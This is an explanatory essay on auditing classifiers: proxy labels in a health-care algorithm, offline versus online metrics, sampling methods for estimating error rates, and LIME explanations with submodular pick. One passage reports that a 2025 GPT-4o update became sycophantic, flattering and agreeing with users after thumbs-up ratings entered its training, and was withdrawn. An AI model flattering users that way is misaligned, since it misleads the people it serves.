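Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms.

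The algorithm gives each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

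Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. Their costs were about equal at the median score, for example, at $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions at the 97th percentile, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, with a difference of $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Even a perfect prediction of costs would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

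The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

There were reasons to use cost as the label. Insurers record it well, the programme is partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. To test the effect of using other labels, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors in the same way and tested them on held-out patients. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each predictor's scores.

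| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A team that measured success by costs would choose the first predictor, even though it selects the fewest Black patients and captures the least illness. The team cannot detect a bad proxy by testing on held-out data if the held-out labels are the same proxy.

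The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But blood tests and blood pressure readings were consistent with this count, showing that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia at equal scores. None of these labels directly measures how much patients benefit from the programme, and health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most.

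### Offline gains and online results

Online companies can often check a metric against the outcome they want. They measure a model "offline" on stored data, then run an A/B test, a randomised trial that shows different versions of the product to different users.

*150 successful machine learning models* (acolyer, 2019) summarises a 2019 paper by Bernardi and colleagues about the travel site Booking.com, which had around 150 models in its products. Projects that introduced machine learning tended to bring higher returns than other successful projects, but improving a model's performance did not necessarily bring more business. Sometimes there was no more value to gain, or the old and new models gave the same results for most users, so few people saw any difference. Sometimes a team had optimised a proxy such as clicks, which did not turn into bookings.

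A more accurate model can also make the product worse in ways that accuracy does not measure. In one experiment, Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages by about 30%, and conversions, the share of visits that end in a booking, fell by around 0.5%. A model that is slightly more accurate but much slower could therefore lose money.

Newer systems have the same problem. Airbnb's *JourneyFormer* model uses guests' past activity to help rank rental listings. According to *JourneyFormer* (2026), updating the model's output in real time instead of once a day improved offline ranking metrics by more than 5% but brought no online gain, because the ranker kept showing guests listings they had already viewed. Guests presumably book many of those listings, which would explain the offline gain, but they could often have found them again without help. Stored data only show what guests booked under the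 old ranking, not what the same guests would have booked under a new one.

Clicks were a poor guide to bookings in another Airbnb project, which chose the cover photo for each listing. The team trained a model to predict clicks on the home page, then used it to pick photos on the search page. *OptiCover* (2026) reports that more engagement there did not necessarily lead to more bookings. In a second version, the team first limited the choice to photos that matched the guest's search. Airbnb credits the improvement on the search page with millions of dollars in extra revenue, apparently from this second version.

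### The clickbait argument

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a practitioner may be right to choose a less accurate model when the metric differs from the product's goal. Their example is a system that recommends articles. Suppose a company has two such systems that predict whether a reader will click, and the more accurate one relies heavily on features of clickbait, headlines that promise more than the article delivers. The company wants readers to keep coming back, but it can't measure that before launch. Its staff may have good reason to think that disappointed readers eventually leave. If explanations of the predictions show that one system depends on clickbait features, the staff can choose the other, even though it predicts clicks less well.

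Unlike the newsgroup headers, clickbait features may keep working after launch, and the system may be exactly as accurate as it was on the validation data. Collecting more representative data would not help.

The argument depends on the staff being right about their readers. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test this example and claim only that clickbait "may hurt user retention". A feature that looks like clickbait might also be common in good articles. The company can't determine from an explanation how much accuracy to give up. Losing one percentage point might be reasonable, while losing 15 might mean that the second system recommends articles nobody wants to read. Airbnb's experience with photos makes the general worry more credible, since clicks and bookings did diverge, but Airbnb established that with a live experiment.

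### Better metrics or human inspection?

If a metric leaves out something important, one option is to change the metric. A metric can cover every case, while an auditor with two hours may get through 120. Once someone has decided how much weight to give misses and false alarms, a computer can compare classifiers A and B without anyone reading a case.

In the Obermeyer study, changing the label removed most of the disparity, whereas doctors who reviewed individual patients corrected very little of it. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Selecting those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. The doctors were choosing patients, not auditing an algorithm, and practical constraints also affected who enrolled. Still,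 an auditor reading cases one at a time would probably have missed the fault, because an explanation that listed past costs and diagnoses would have looked sensible.

It would have been more useful to ask about the label. For health care, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A team can ask this before training a model.

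Companies can also test which offline metrics predict online results. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran an experiment at the online retailer OTTO in which a single model served several groups of visitors, with different offline performance for each group. They found offline metrics that tracked clicks, purchases after a click and units sold. *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models* describes a similar but larger check by Amazon researchers, who made 114 comparisons between pairs of ranking models and judged them by units purchased over billions of queries. But such checks need a live product, many users and an outcome that arrives quickly, and a hospital about to deploy its first classifier has none of these.

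The main reply to the objection is that somebody must notice what a metric misses before anyone can improve it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity because they thought to compare the health of patients with the same score. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost reliably measures how much care people use.

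A more recent example is GPT-4o, then the main language model behind ChatGPT. It writes text instead of choosing from fixed labels, but OpenAI also had to decide whether its test results justified a release. According to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025), the company released an update on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily.

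Part of the cause was the use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a proxy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added these ratings to the training signal, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People may well give a thumbs-up to an answer because it flatters them.

OpenAI says its offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers used the model directly and said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

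That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. The testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A company that stopped every release because a few testers felt uneasy would release very little. But the testers had noticed something that the offline metrics and a live experiment had not shown, so even an online test does not protect against such problems if it measures only whether users like the output.

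A better metric is the right remedy when a team knows what it wants and can count it in time, as with the costs of misses and false alarms. Metrics are also better for finding faults like the one in the cost label, which appear only when somebody compares many patients. Inspection is more useful when the goal is vague or takes months to measure, but only if the fault is visible in individual cases or their explanations, as with flattery and clickbait features. The team then needs a metric to find out how serious the fault is. For example, if an inspector finds three flattering replies among 120, the team still has to write a test for flattery and run it on both the old and new versions.

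## Random samples and samples chosen to estimate the error rate

An auditor can inspect cases to estimate how often a classifier errs or to discover how it errs, and a sample that suits one aim can be poor for the other. Suppose a spam filter mislabels 5% of emails. To estimate that rate, the auditor needs emails in their natural proportions, so about 95 of every 100 they read will be labeled correctly. Most of those 95 reveal little about how the filter goes wrong, although some may be labeled correctly only because of a shortcut like the newsgroup headers. If the auditor instead reads only emails with a score near 0.5, they will probably find many more mistakes, but they can't use that sample to estimate the overall error rate.

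The pool is the collection of cases the auditor can draw from, and a random sample gives each of them the same chance of selection. Random sampling is the benchmark for both aims because it requires no guess about where the mistakes are.

### The chance of seeing a failure

If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of cases, one random case misses it with probability $1-p$, and $B$ independent cases all miss it with probability $(1-p)^B$. The auditor therefore sees it at least once with probability

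$$1-(1-p)^B$$

| Frequency of the failure | Chance of seeing it in 10 cases | Chance of seeing it in 120 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.8% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 70% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 2,995 |

An auditor who reads 120 randomly chosen cases will almost certainly see a failure that affects one case in 20. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one case in 1,000, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 cases, which takes about 50 hours at a minute per case.

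Seeing a failure once may not be enough either, because a single strange mistake can look like an accident. A sample of 120 cases has only a 34% chance of including at least two examples of a failure that occurs in 1% of cases.

### No errors in 120 cases

If the auditor reads 120 random cases and finds no errors, the textbook confidence interval is useless. Its margin is zero when the observed accuracy is 100%, which wrongly implies that 120 cases are enough to prove the classifier perfect.

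A better approach is to find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$, which is called the rule of three. After 120 cases with no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is 2.5%. At that limit, a classifier that handles a million emails a month would make 25,000 mistakes a month.

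Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three for samples of more than 30. They wrote for surgeons, some of whom claimed that none of their patients had died or had complications. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above about 3%. In smaller samples the rule sets the limit too high. For 10 cases with no adverse events, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

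The rule also works for a single type of failure, as long as the auditor would recognise it. If they would notice only half of the instances they read, the upper limit on its rate after 120 apparently clean cases doubles to 5%.

### Correcting a sample with extra errors

Auditors often have some idea of where mistakes are likely. Imagine a pool of 10,000 cases, 1,000 of which look suspicious, perhaps because the classifier's confidence is low. An auditor inspects 100 random cases from the suspicious part and 100 from the rest, and finds 30 errors and 2 errors. The raw error rate in the sample is 32 out of 200, or 16%. But suspicious cases make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the pool, so the auditor has to weight each part by its real size:

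$$0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 4.8\%$$

Each suspicious case in the sample represents 10 cases in the pool, and each ordinary case represents 90. One more error among the ordinary cases would therefore raise the estimated error rate by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for one more error among the suspicious cases.

If the true error rates in the two parts are 30% and 2%, the auditor can calculate how well different ways of choosing 200 cases to inspect would work.

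| Suspicious cases read | Ordinary cases read | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in a typical random sample) | 180 | 10 | 1.5 points |
| 53 | 147 | 19 | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 0 | 60 | No estimate possible |

Reading 53 suspicious cases and 147 ordinary ones gives the most precise estimate. Statisticians call this split Neyman allocation. The number of cases read from each part is proportional to the part's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies an approximate version to language models.

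Reading only suspicious cases finds six times as many errors as reading a random sample, but it leaves out 9,000 cases. Those cases contain 180 of the pool's 480 errors, and these 180 may be of a different kind from the errors in the suspicious cases. Finding 60 errors may also reveal fewer than 60 distinct faults, because many of the errors could be the same mistake repeated.

### Active risk estimation

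An auditor can give every case its own chance of selection instead of dividing the pool into two parts. In *Active Risk Estimation*, Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010) worked out which chances make the estimate most precise. One of their motivating examples was a medical diagnosis system whose supplier keeps the training records confidential, so the buyer has to label new cases to evaluate it.

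Let $c(x)$ be the classifier's confidence in the label it chose for case $x$, and let $R_0$ be the average of $1-c(x)$ over the pool, which is the error rate implied by the classifier's own scores. The chance of selecting $x$ should then be

$$q(x) \propto \sqrt{(1-2R_0)\,(1-c(x)) + R_0^2}$$

If $R_0$ is 5%, a case with a confidence of 0.6 is 5.6 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a confidence of 0.99. To correct for this, the estimate weights each case by the inverse of its chance:

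$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i / q(x_i)}{\sum_i 1/q(x_i)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label. The uncertain case gets 1/5.6 the weight of the confident one. The estimate still has a small bias, but this shrinks faster than the random error as the sample grows.

Sawade and colleagues tested this on a spam filter trained on emails from June 2007 to February 2008. The filter misclassified 2.45% of the pool, which consisted of later emails, up to October 2008. Averaged over 1,000 repetitions, 70 emails chosen by their method gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 random ones. The method also reduced the number of labels needed to evaluate classifiers that distinguish handwritten fours from nines, when the training and test images came from different collections. In *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010) derived the best probabilities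 for selecting cases to estimate the F-score instead of the error rate.

The method did worse than random sampling when the classifier was naive Bayes, a simple model that treats all features as independent and therefore often gives extreme scores. Naive Bayes made several mistakes with extreme confidence, and the sampler rarely selected them. Sampling based on a classifier's uncertainty saves labels only if the classifier is uncertain where it errs, so finding high-confidence errors requires a different kind of search.

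A sample without errors is also a problem here because it has no measured variance, so the confidence interval that Sawade and colleagues derived shrinks to a single point. Partly for this reason, their intervals contained the true error rate less often than they should have, although they were more reliable than the intervals from random samples.

### Active testing with a second model

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model, called a surrogate, to choose cases for labeling rather than relying on the classifier's own confidence. The surrogate predicts the label of every case in the pool. To estimate accuracy, the method selects each case with a probability proportional to the surrogate's estimate of the chance that the classifier's label is wrong. After a person labels the selected case, the team can retrain the surrogate with the new label and select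 again.

Suppose the pool has $N$ cases and the budget allows $M$ labels. Let $q_m$ be the chance of selection, at step $m$, of the case selected at that step, and let $u_m$ be the chance it would have had if all the remaining cases were equally likely. Its weight is

$$w_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

The estimated error rate is the average of $w_m\ell_m$. Kossen and colleagues took this formula from earlier work by Farquhar and others. It makes the estimate unbiased even though each case can enter the sample only once. If all the remaining cases have the same chance of being chosen at each step, every weight is 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average. With 10,000 cases and 100 labels, the first case chosen has a weight of about 0.21 if its chance of being chosen was five times the uniform chance, and about 1.99 if it was half the uniform chance.

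If the chances were exactly proportional to the true penalties, a single label would give the exact error rate. That would require knowing every answer in advance, but a good surrogate helps by approximating the penalties. A bad surrogate makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. Kossen and colleagues also gave every case a minimum chance of selection, since a case with almost no chance would have a very large weight if it were selected.

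In experiments on standard collections of small images, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision for two of the three large classifiers. For the third, which sorted images into 100 classes, it needed about half as many. Estimates from uncertain cases selected without the weights clearly overstated the error.

The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. For a classifier of clothing images trained on only 250 examples, using the classifier as its own surrogate was worse than random sampling. The best surrogate was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and needs much less computation. It didn't have to be more accurate than the classifier, because it made different mistakes and so could disagree where the classifier was wrong. Groups of separately trained networks helped for a similar reason and caught many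 of the confident mistakes that a single network missed.

Retraining a surrogate after every label can require a lot of computing, as *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) points out. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided this by putting a few labelled examples into a language model's prompt and using that model as the surrogate without ever updating it. The surrogate could be ten times smaller than the model under test. On four text-classification tasks, their method reduced the error of the estimates by a median of 32% compared with random sampling.

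It failed badly for one pair of models on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. Berrada and colleagues looked at the 45 sentences where the tested model's penalty was highest and found that 75% were mislabelled. Their penalty grows steeply when a model is confident and wrong, unlike the 0 or 1 used above. The surrogate was probably just as confident as the tested model on these sentences, so the sampler rarely selected them, and any it did select had a large effect on the estimate. Removing the sentences with the highest penalties solved the problem. A weaker surrogate had worked well even with the wrong labels included.

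An auditor normally runs active testing only once, so they can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues estimated this variation by repeatedly resampling the weighted penalties from one run. For most runs with at least 100 labels, their nominal 95% intervals for the size of the error were right about 94% of the time. Below 100 labels, the error estimates were much less accurate, which is a concern for an audit with a budget of 120 labels.

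### Machine labels corrected by human ones

A team can also have a machine, such as a large language model, check every case in the pool. Machine checks are cheap, but averaging them gives a biased estimate if the machine makes systematic mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to correct this bias with a small number of human labels. A person checks $n$ random cases that the machine has also checked, and the difference between their verdicts is used to correct the machine's average over $N$ further cases:

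$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - y_i)$$

Here $g$ is the machine's judgment of a label and $y$ is the human's, where 1 means an error and 0 means a correct label. The estimator is related to much older methods from survey statistics.

Suppose the machine flags 8% of 10,000 cases as errors. In a separate random sample of 200 cases, it flags 18, or 9%. A person confirms 11 of those and finds one error that the machine missed, so the error rate based on human labels is 6%. The machine overstates the error rate by 3 points in this sample, which gives a corrected estimate of 8% − 3% = 5%. Its 95% margin of error is 2.8 points, compared with 3.3 points for the estimate from the 200 human labels alone.

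The team can get a more precise estimate by giving less weight to the machine's verdicts. It multiplies each $g$ by a number $\lambda$, so that $\lambda = 0$ leaves the verdicts out and $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the machine is biased. In this example the best value is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 5.4% with a margin of 2.3 points. With human labels alone, the team would need a sample of about 420 to be that precise. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, calls this number the effective sample size.

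The better the machine's verdicts predict the human ones, the fewer human labels a team needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a machine explaining a share $R^2$ of the variation in the human verdicts reduces the number of human labels needed by about that share. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.53, so the team needs about half as many human labels. The reduction would be much smaller if the machine tended to err on the same cases as the classifier, because it would mark many of the classifier's mistakes as correct.

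### When the savings disappear

A team rarely knows the best $\lambda$ and usually estimates it from the same few human labels. The developers of this tuned version wrote that its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this holds only for large samples. If the machine's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, the tuned estimate is worse than ignoring the machine, because the team adds the noise in $\lambda$ and gains nothing. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation between the two sets of verdicts has to exceed

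$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

The threshold is 0.24 for 20 human labels and 0.09 for 120. Most usable machine judges should exceed the second. But each verdict is only a zero or a one, recording whether the classifier erred. If it errs on 5% of cases, 120 labeled cases will include only about six errors, which gives the team little evidence of how well the machine detects them.

The intervals can also be too narrow. In an experiment with protein data, the machine predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, yet with 20 labels the nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 87% of the time. A team can avoid this extra narrowing by choosing $\lambda$ with one half of the labels and computing the estimate with the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals are also too narrow if the machine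 was trained on the cases used for the estimate.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines machine labels with active testing. The method selects cases where the machine labels are likely to predict the true penalty poorly, then applies the weights that Kossen and colleagues used. It gave more accurate estimates than earlier methods on tabular and image data, but it still depends on a suitable $\lambda$. If the penalties implied by machine and human labels vary by about the same amount, $\lambda = 1$ reduces the variance only when the correlation between the two parts of the estimate is above 0.5, and $\lambda = 0.5$ only when it is above 0.25. Below those levels, the machine labels make the estimate less precise.

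With a budget of 120 cases and an untested machine judge, a plain random sample is often a sensible choice. Its main weakness is that any one sample may be unrepresentative, which matters more if a team reuses it to test every new version of a classifier. *HoloCosm* (2026), a study of how to shrink large benchmarks, drew ten random subsets at each of several sizes and found that random selection worked well on average, but some subsets represented the full benchmark much better than others. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports the same pattern.

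### The pool has to come from deployment

All of these methods estimate the error rate in the pool. The weights correct only for how the auditor selected cases from it. With a pool of newsgroup posts, active testing would need fewer labels to measure the newsgroup classifier's accuracy on such posts, but it would not measure the classifier's accuracy on web pages.

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), a follow-up to active testing, states the assumption that the pool comes from the distribution on which the team wants to measure the error, which may differ from the training distribution. This is why Sawade and colleagues filled their pool with emails that arrived after the training period. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form also requires the human-labelled cases to come from the same population as the rest. If a person labels last year's emails and the machine labels this year's,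 the correction may be wrong, because the machine may make different mistakes on new kinds of spam.

Before launch, a team can sometimes build a suitable pool by running the classifier on real inputs without acting on its labels. A hospital could do this with a sepsis model for a month and then have doctors review a weighted sample of patient records. A company whose product has no users yet has no such inputs. It can still draw a random sample from its validation data, but the resulting interval for the error rate will apply only to those data.

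## Cases chosen to cover what the model relies on

To find faults, an auditor can choose cases by what the classifier relied on when it labelled them. This can expose shortcuts like the newsgroup headers, which appear constantly in explanations but rarely in a search for mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues built an algorithm that chooses cases this way. It explains every case in the pool with LIME, then picks B cases whose explanations together contain as many of the important features as possible.

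### How LIME explains one label

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means it needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier. "Local" means each explanation describes the classifier's behaviour on inputs close to one case, which may differ from its behaviour elsewhere.

As with the newsgroup post, LIME removes random parts of the input, runs the classifier on the altered copies and fits a simple formula to the scores. The parts must be recognisable to a person, such as words in a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in a photograph, even if the classifier uses quite different features. LIME makes thousands of copies, randomly choosing how many parts to keep in each one and then which parts. The formula is linear and uses at most $K$ parts.

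In the blog post *LIME*, the input is the sentence "I hate this movie", and the copies include "I hate movie" and "I this movie". Suppose a classifier scores a sentence 0.9 for "negative" if it contains "hate" and 0.3 otherwise. The formula that fits all the copies is 0.3, plus 0.6 if "hate" is present, so the explanation is the single word "hate" with a weight of 0.6.

Copies closer to the original count for more when LIME fits the formula. For an original $x$ and a copy $z$, the weight is

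$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which depends here on the share of words that remain. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a copy of a four-word sentence that lacks one word has a weight of 0.75, and a copy that lacks three words has a weight of 0.02. LIME then looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

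$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for the copy, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy still has. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with Lasso, a type of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then sets their weights by ordinary least squares.

Removing several words at once matters when a classifier needs only one of them. Suppose a review contains both "hate" and "awful", and the classifier gives 0.9 if either word is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting either word alone leaves the score at 0.9, so a method that deletes one word at a time would give neither any weight. Some of LIME's copies of the review lack both words, so both get a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this problem in a simpler explainer they used for comparison, which removes one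 word at a time and did badly on decision trees.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also tests whether LIME finds the words a classifier relies on. The test used logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any review of a book or DVD, so the true list was known. LIME's explanations contained over 90% of these words on average. This is good evidence for simple models, but the same test can't be run on a large neural network because nobody has the true list.

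An explanation can only point to parts of the input. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no patch of the image explains the label. A word list also can't show that a text classifier relies on the length of a post. A linear formula may fit badly if the classifier's behaviour is complicated even close to the case being explained, but LIME can measure the fit on the altered copies it makes of that case and report it to the user.

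### Submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues call their pick step submodular pick, and SP-LIME when it uses LIME explanations. It starts from a matrix $W$ with one row per case and one column per word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of word $j$'s weight in the explanation of case $i$, ignoring its sign, or 0 if the explanation doesn't include the word. Each word then gets an importance:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

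The square root limits the advantage of common words. A word that appears in 100 explanations is 10 times as important as a word that appears in one explanation with the same weight. With a plain sum, it would be 100 times as important.

The coverage of a set of cases $V$ is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\big]\; I_j$$

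The algorithm looks for the B cases with the highest coverage. It searches greedily, starting with no cases and repeatedly adding the one that raises coverage most. A word counts as covered even if its weight in the chosen explanation is tiny. Showing a word a second time adds nothing to coverage, so the algorithm avoids cases whose explanations repeat each other.

In an example with five texts and a budget of two, every entry of $W$ is either 0 or 1. Feature 2 appears in four explanations, so its importance is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Feature 3 appears in three and has an importance of 1.73. The other four features appear once each and have an importance of 1.

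| Text | Features in its explanation | Coverage on its own | Gain after the fourth text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 3.73 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3.73 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 4.73 | already picked |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 2.00 | 2 |

The algorithm picks text 4, then text 5, and reaches a coverage of 6.73. The auditor never sees feature 1. Trying every pair would not help, because no other pair has a coverage as high.

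If feature 1 is a shortcut, such as a hospital tag in one image out of five, the auditor will miss it every time they run the algorithm on this matrix. Two texts drawn at random would include text 1 in 40% of draws, but random pairs do worse on everything else, with an average coverage of 5.16. With a budget of three, submodular pick always shows text 1, while a random draw shows it 60% of the time. But a larger budget also means more explanations to read, and *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) warns that a model may become harder to understand as the number of explanations grows.

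Features 4, 5 and 6 are as rare as feature 1, but the auditor sees all of them because feature 4 shares a text with two common features, and features 5 and 6 occur together. So when the budget is tight, choosing cases for coverage first leaves out a rare shortcut that occurs in otherwise ordinary cases. Real budgets are tight in this sense, since six posts with six words each can show at most 36 words, and a newsgroup classifier may use thousands.

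### The greedy guarantee

There are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose six cases from 10,000, so an exhaustive search is impractical. The problem is also NP-hard, which means no known method always solves it quickly. The greedy search comes close to the best coverage because coverage has two properties. Adding a case never lowers coverage (it is monotone), and a case never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it (it is submodular). For example, text 2 adds 3.73 to the coverage of an empty set but nothing to a set that already contains text 4.

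Let $C^*$ be the best coverage that B cases can reach, and $c$ the coverage that the greedy search has so far. Adding all B cases of the best set would raise the coverage to at least $C^*$, a gain of at least $C^* - c$. Because gains only shrink as a set grows, the B cases' separate gains must sum to at least this much. At least one of them therefore gains $(C^*-c)/B$ or more, and the greedy search picks a case at least as good. Each pick leaves at most a share $1 - 1/B$ of the gap, so after B picks

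$$C^* - c \;\le\; \left(1-\frac{1}{B}\right)^{B} C^* \;\le\; \frac{C^*}{e}$$

The greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee rises to 75% for a budget of two cases and 67% for six.

Greedy selection, which adds the text that most increases coverage at each step, can miss the best set. Suppose a person can inspect two of three texts, whose explanations contain features {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. Features 2 and 3 appear in two texts each, so they have a weight of 1.41, while features 1 and 4 have a weight of 1. Greedy selection picks the third text first because it has the highest coverage, 2.83. Either of the other texts then adds 1, for a total of 3.83, but the first two texts together would cover 4.83.

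*The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*, a blog post from 2015, gives this proof and a way to speed up the search. A case's gain can only fall as the set grows, so its gain in an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. The program recalculates gains from the highest limit down and stops once a new gain is higher than every remaining limit. It usually recalculates gains for only a small part of the pool.

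In practice, the greedy search seems to do much better than its guarantee. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) used the same search on a related coverage problem. When choosing five explanations out of 100, it reached on average 97% to 99% of the best possible coverage on four datasets, so an auditor has little reason to worry about the search. But the guarantee doesn't apply to finding faults, and a set with nearly perfect coverage can still leave out the one feature that matters.

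### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the pick step with simulated users who had to choose between two classifiers. They added ten artificial features to the book and DVD reviews to imitate shortcuts that stop working after deployment. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other, so it was a weak clue to the label. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class and no longer helped predict the label.

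They then trained pairs of 30-tree random forests until they had pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other and whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%, so validation accuracy could not identify the better forest. The simulated user looked at B explanations from the validation set and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. The user then chose the forest with fewer validation predictions that depended on the marked features.

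Over 800 runs, SP-LIME identified the better forest more often than any other combination of explainer and pick step. Its lead over LIME with random picks was largest when the user saw only a few explanations, as expected, since a large random sample will include the same features.

The simulation favours submodular pick in two ways. The simulated user recognises every artificial feature as soon as it appears, which a real auditor might not. The artificial features are also more common than most words in a review, and coverage gives more weight to common features. The runs show that submodular pick finds widespread shortcuts quickly, but they don't test rare ones.

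### Crowd workers

In the next experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether the original newsgroup classifier or the cleaned one would do better in the real world. The cleaned classifier does better on web pages. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Before choosing, each worker saw six posts with side-by-side explanations from both classifiers, each with up to six words.

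The experiment had four conditions with 100 workers each. The explanations came from either LIME or the simpler explainer that removes words one at a time, and the posts were chosen either at random or by submodular pick. Workers in every condition tended to choose the better classifier, although held-out accuracy favours the worse one. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, reports a 75% success rate for LIME with random picks. Submodular pick improved on random picks with both explainers, and LIME beat the simpler explainer with both kinds of pick. With 100 workers, a 75% rate has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so small differences between conditions could be due to chance, but Ribeiro and colleagues describe the gain from submodular pick as large.

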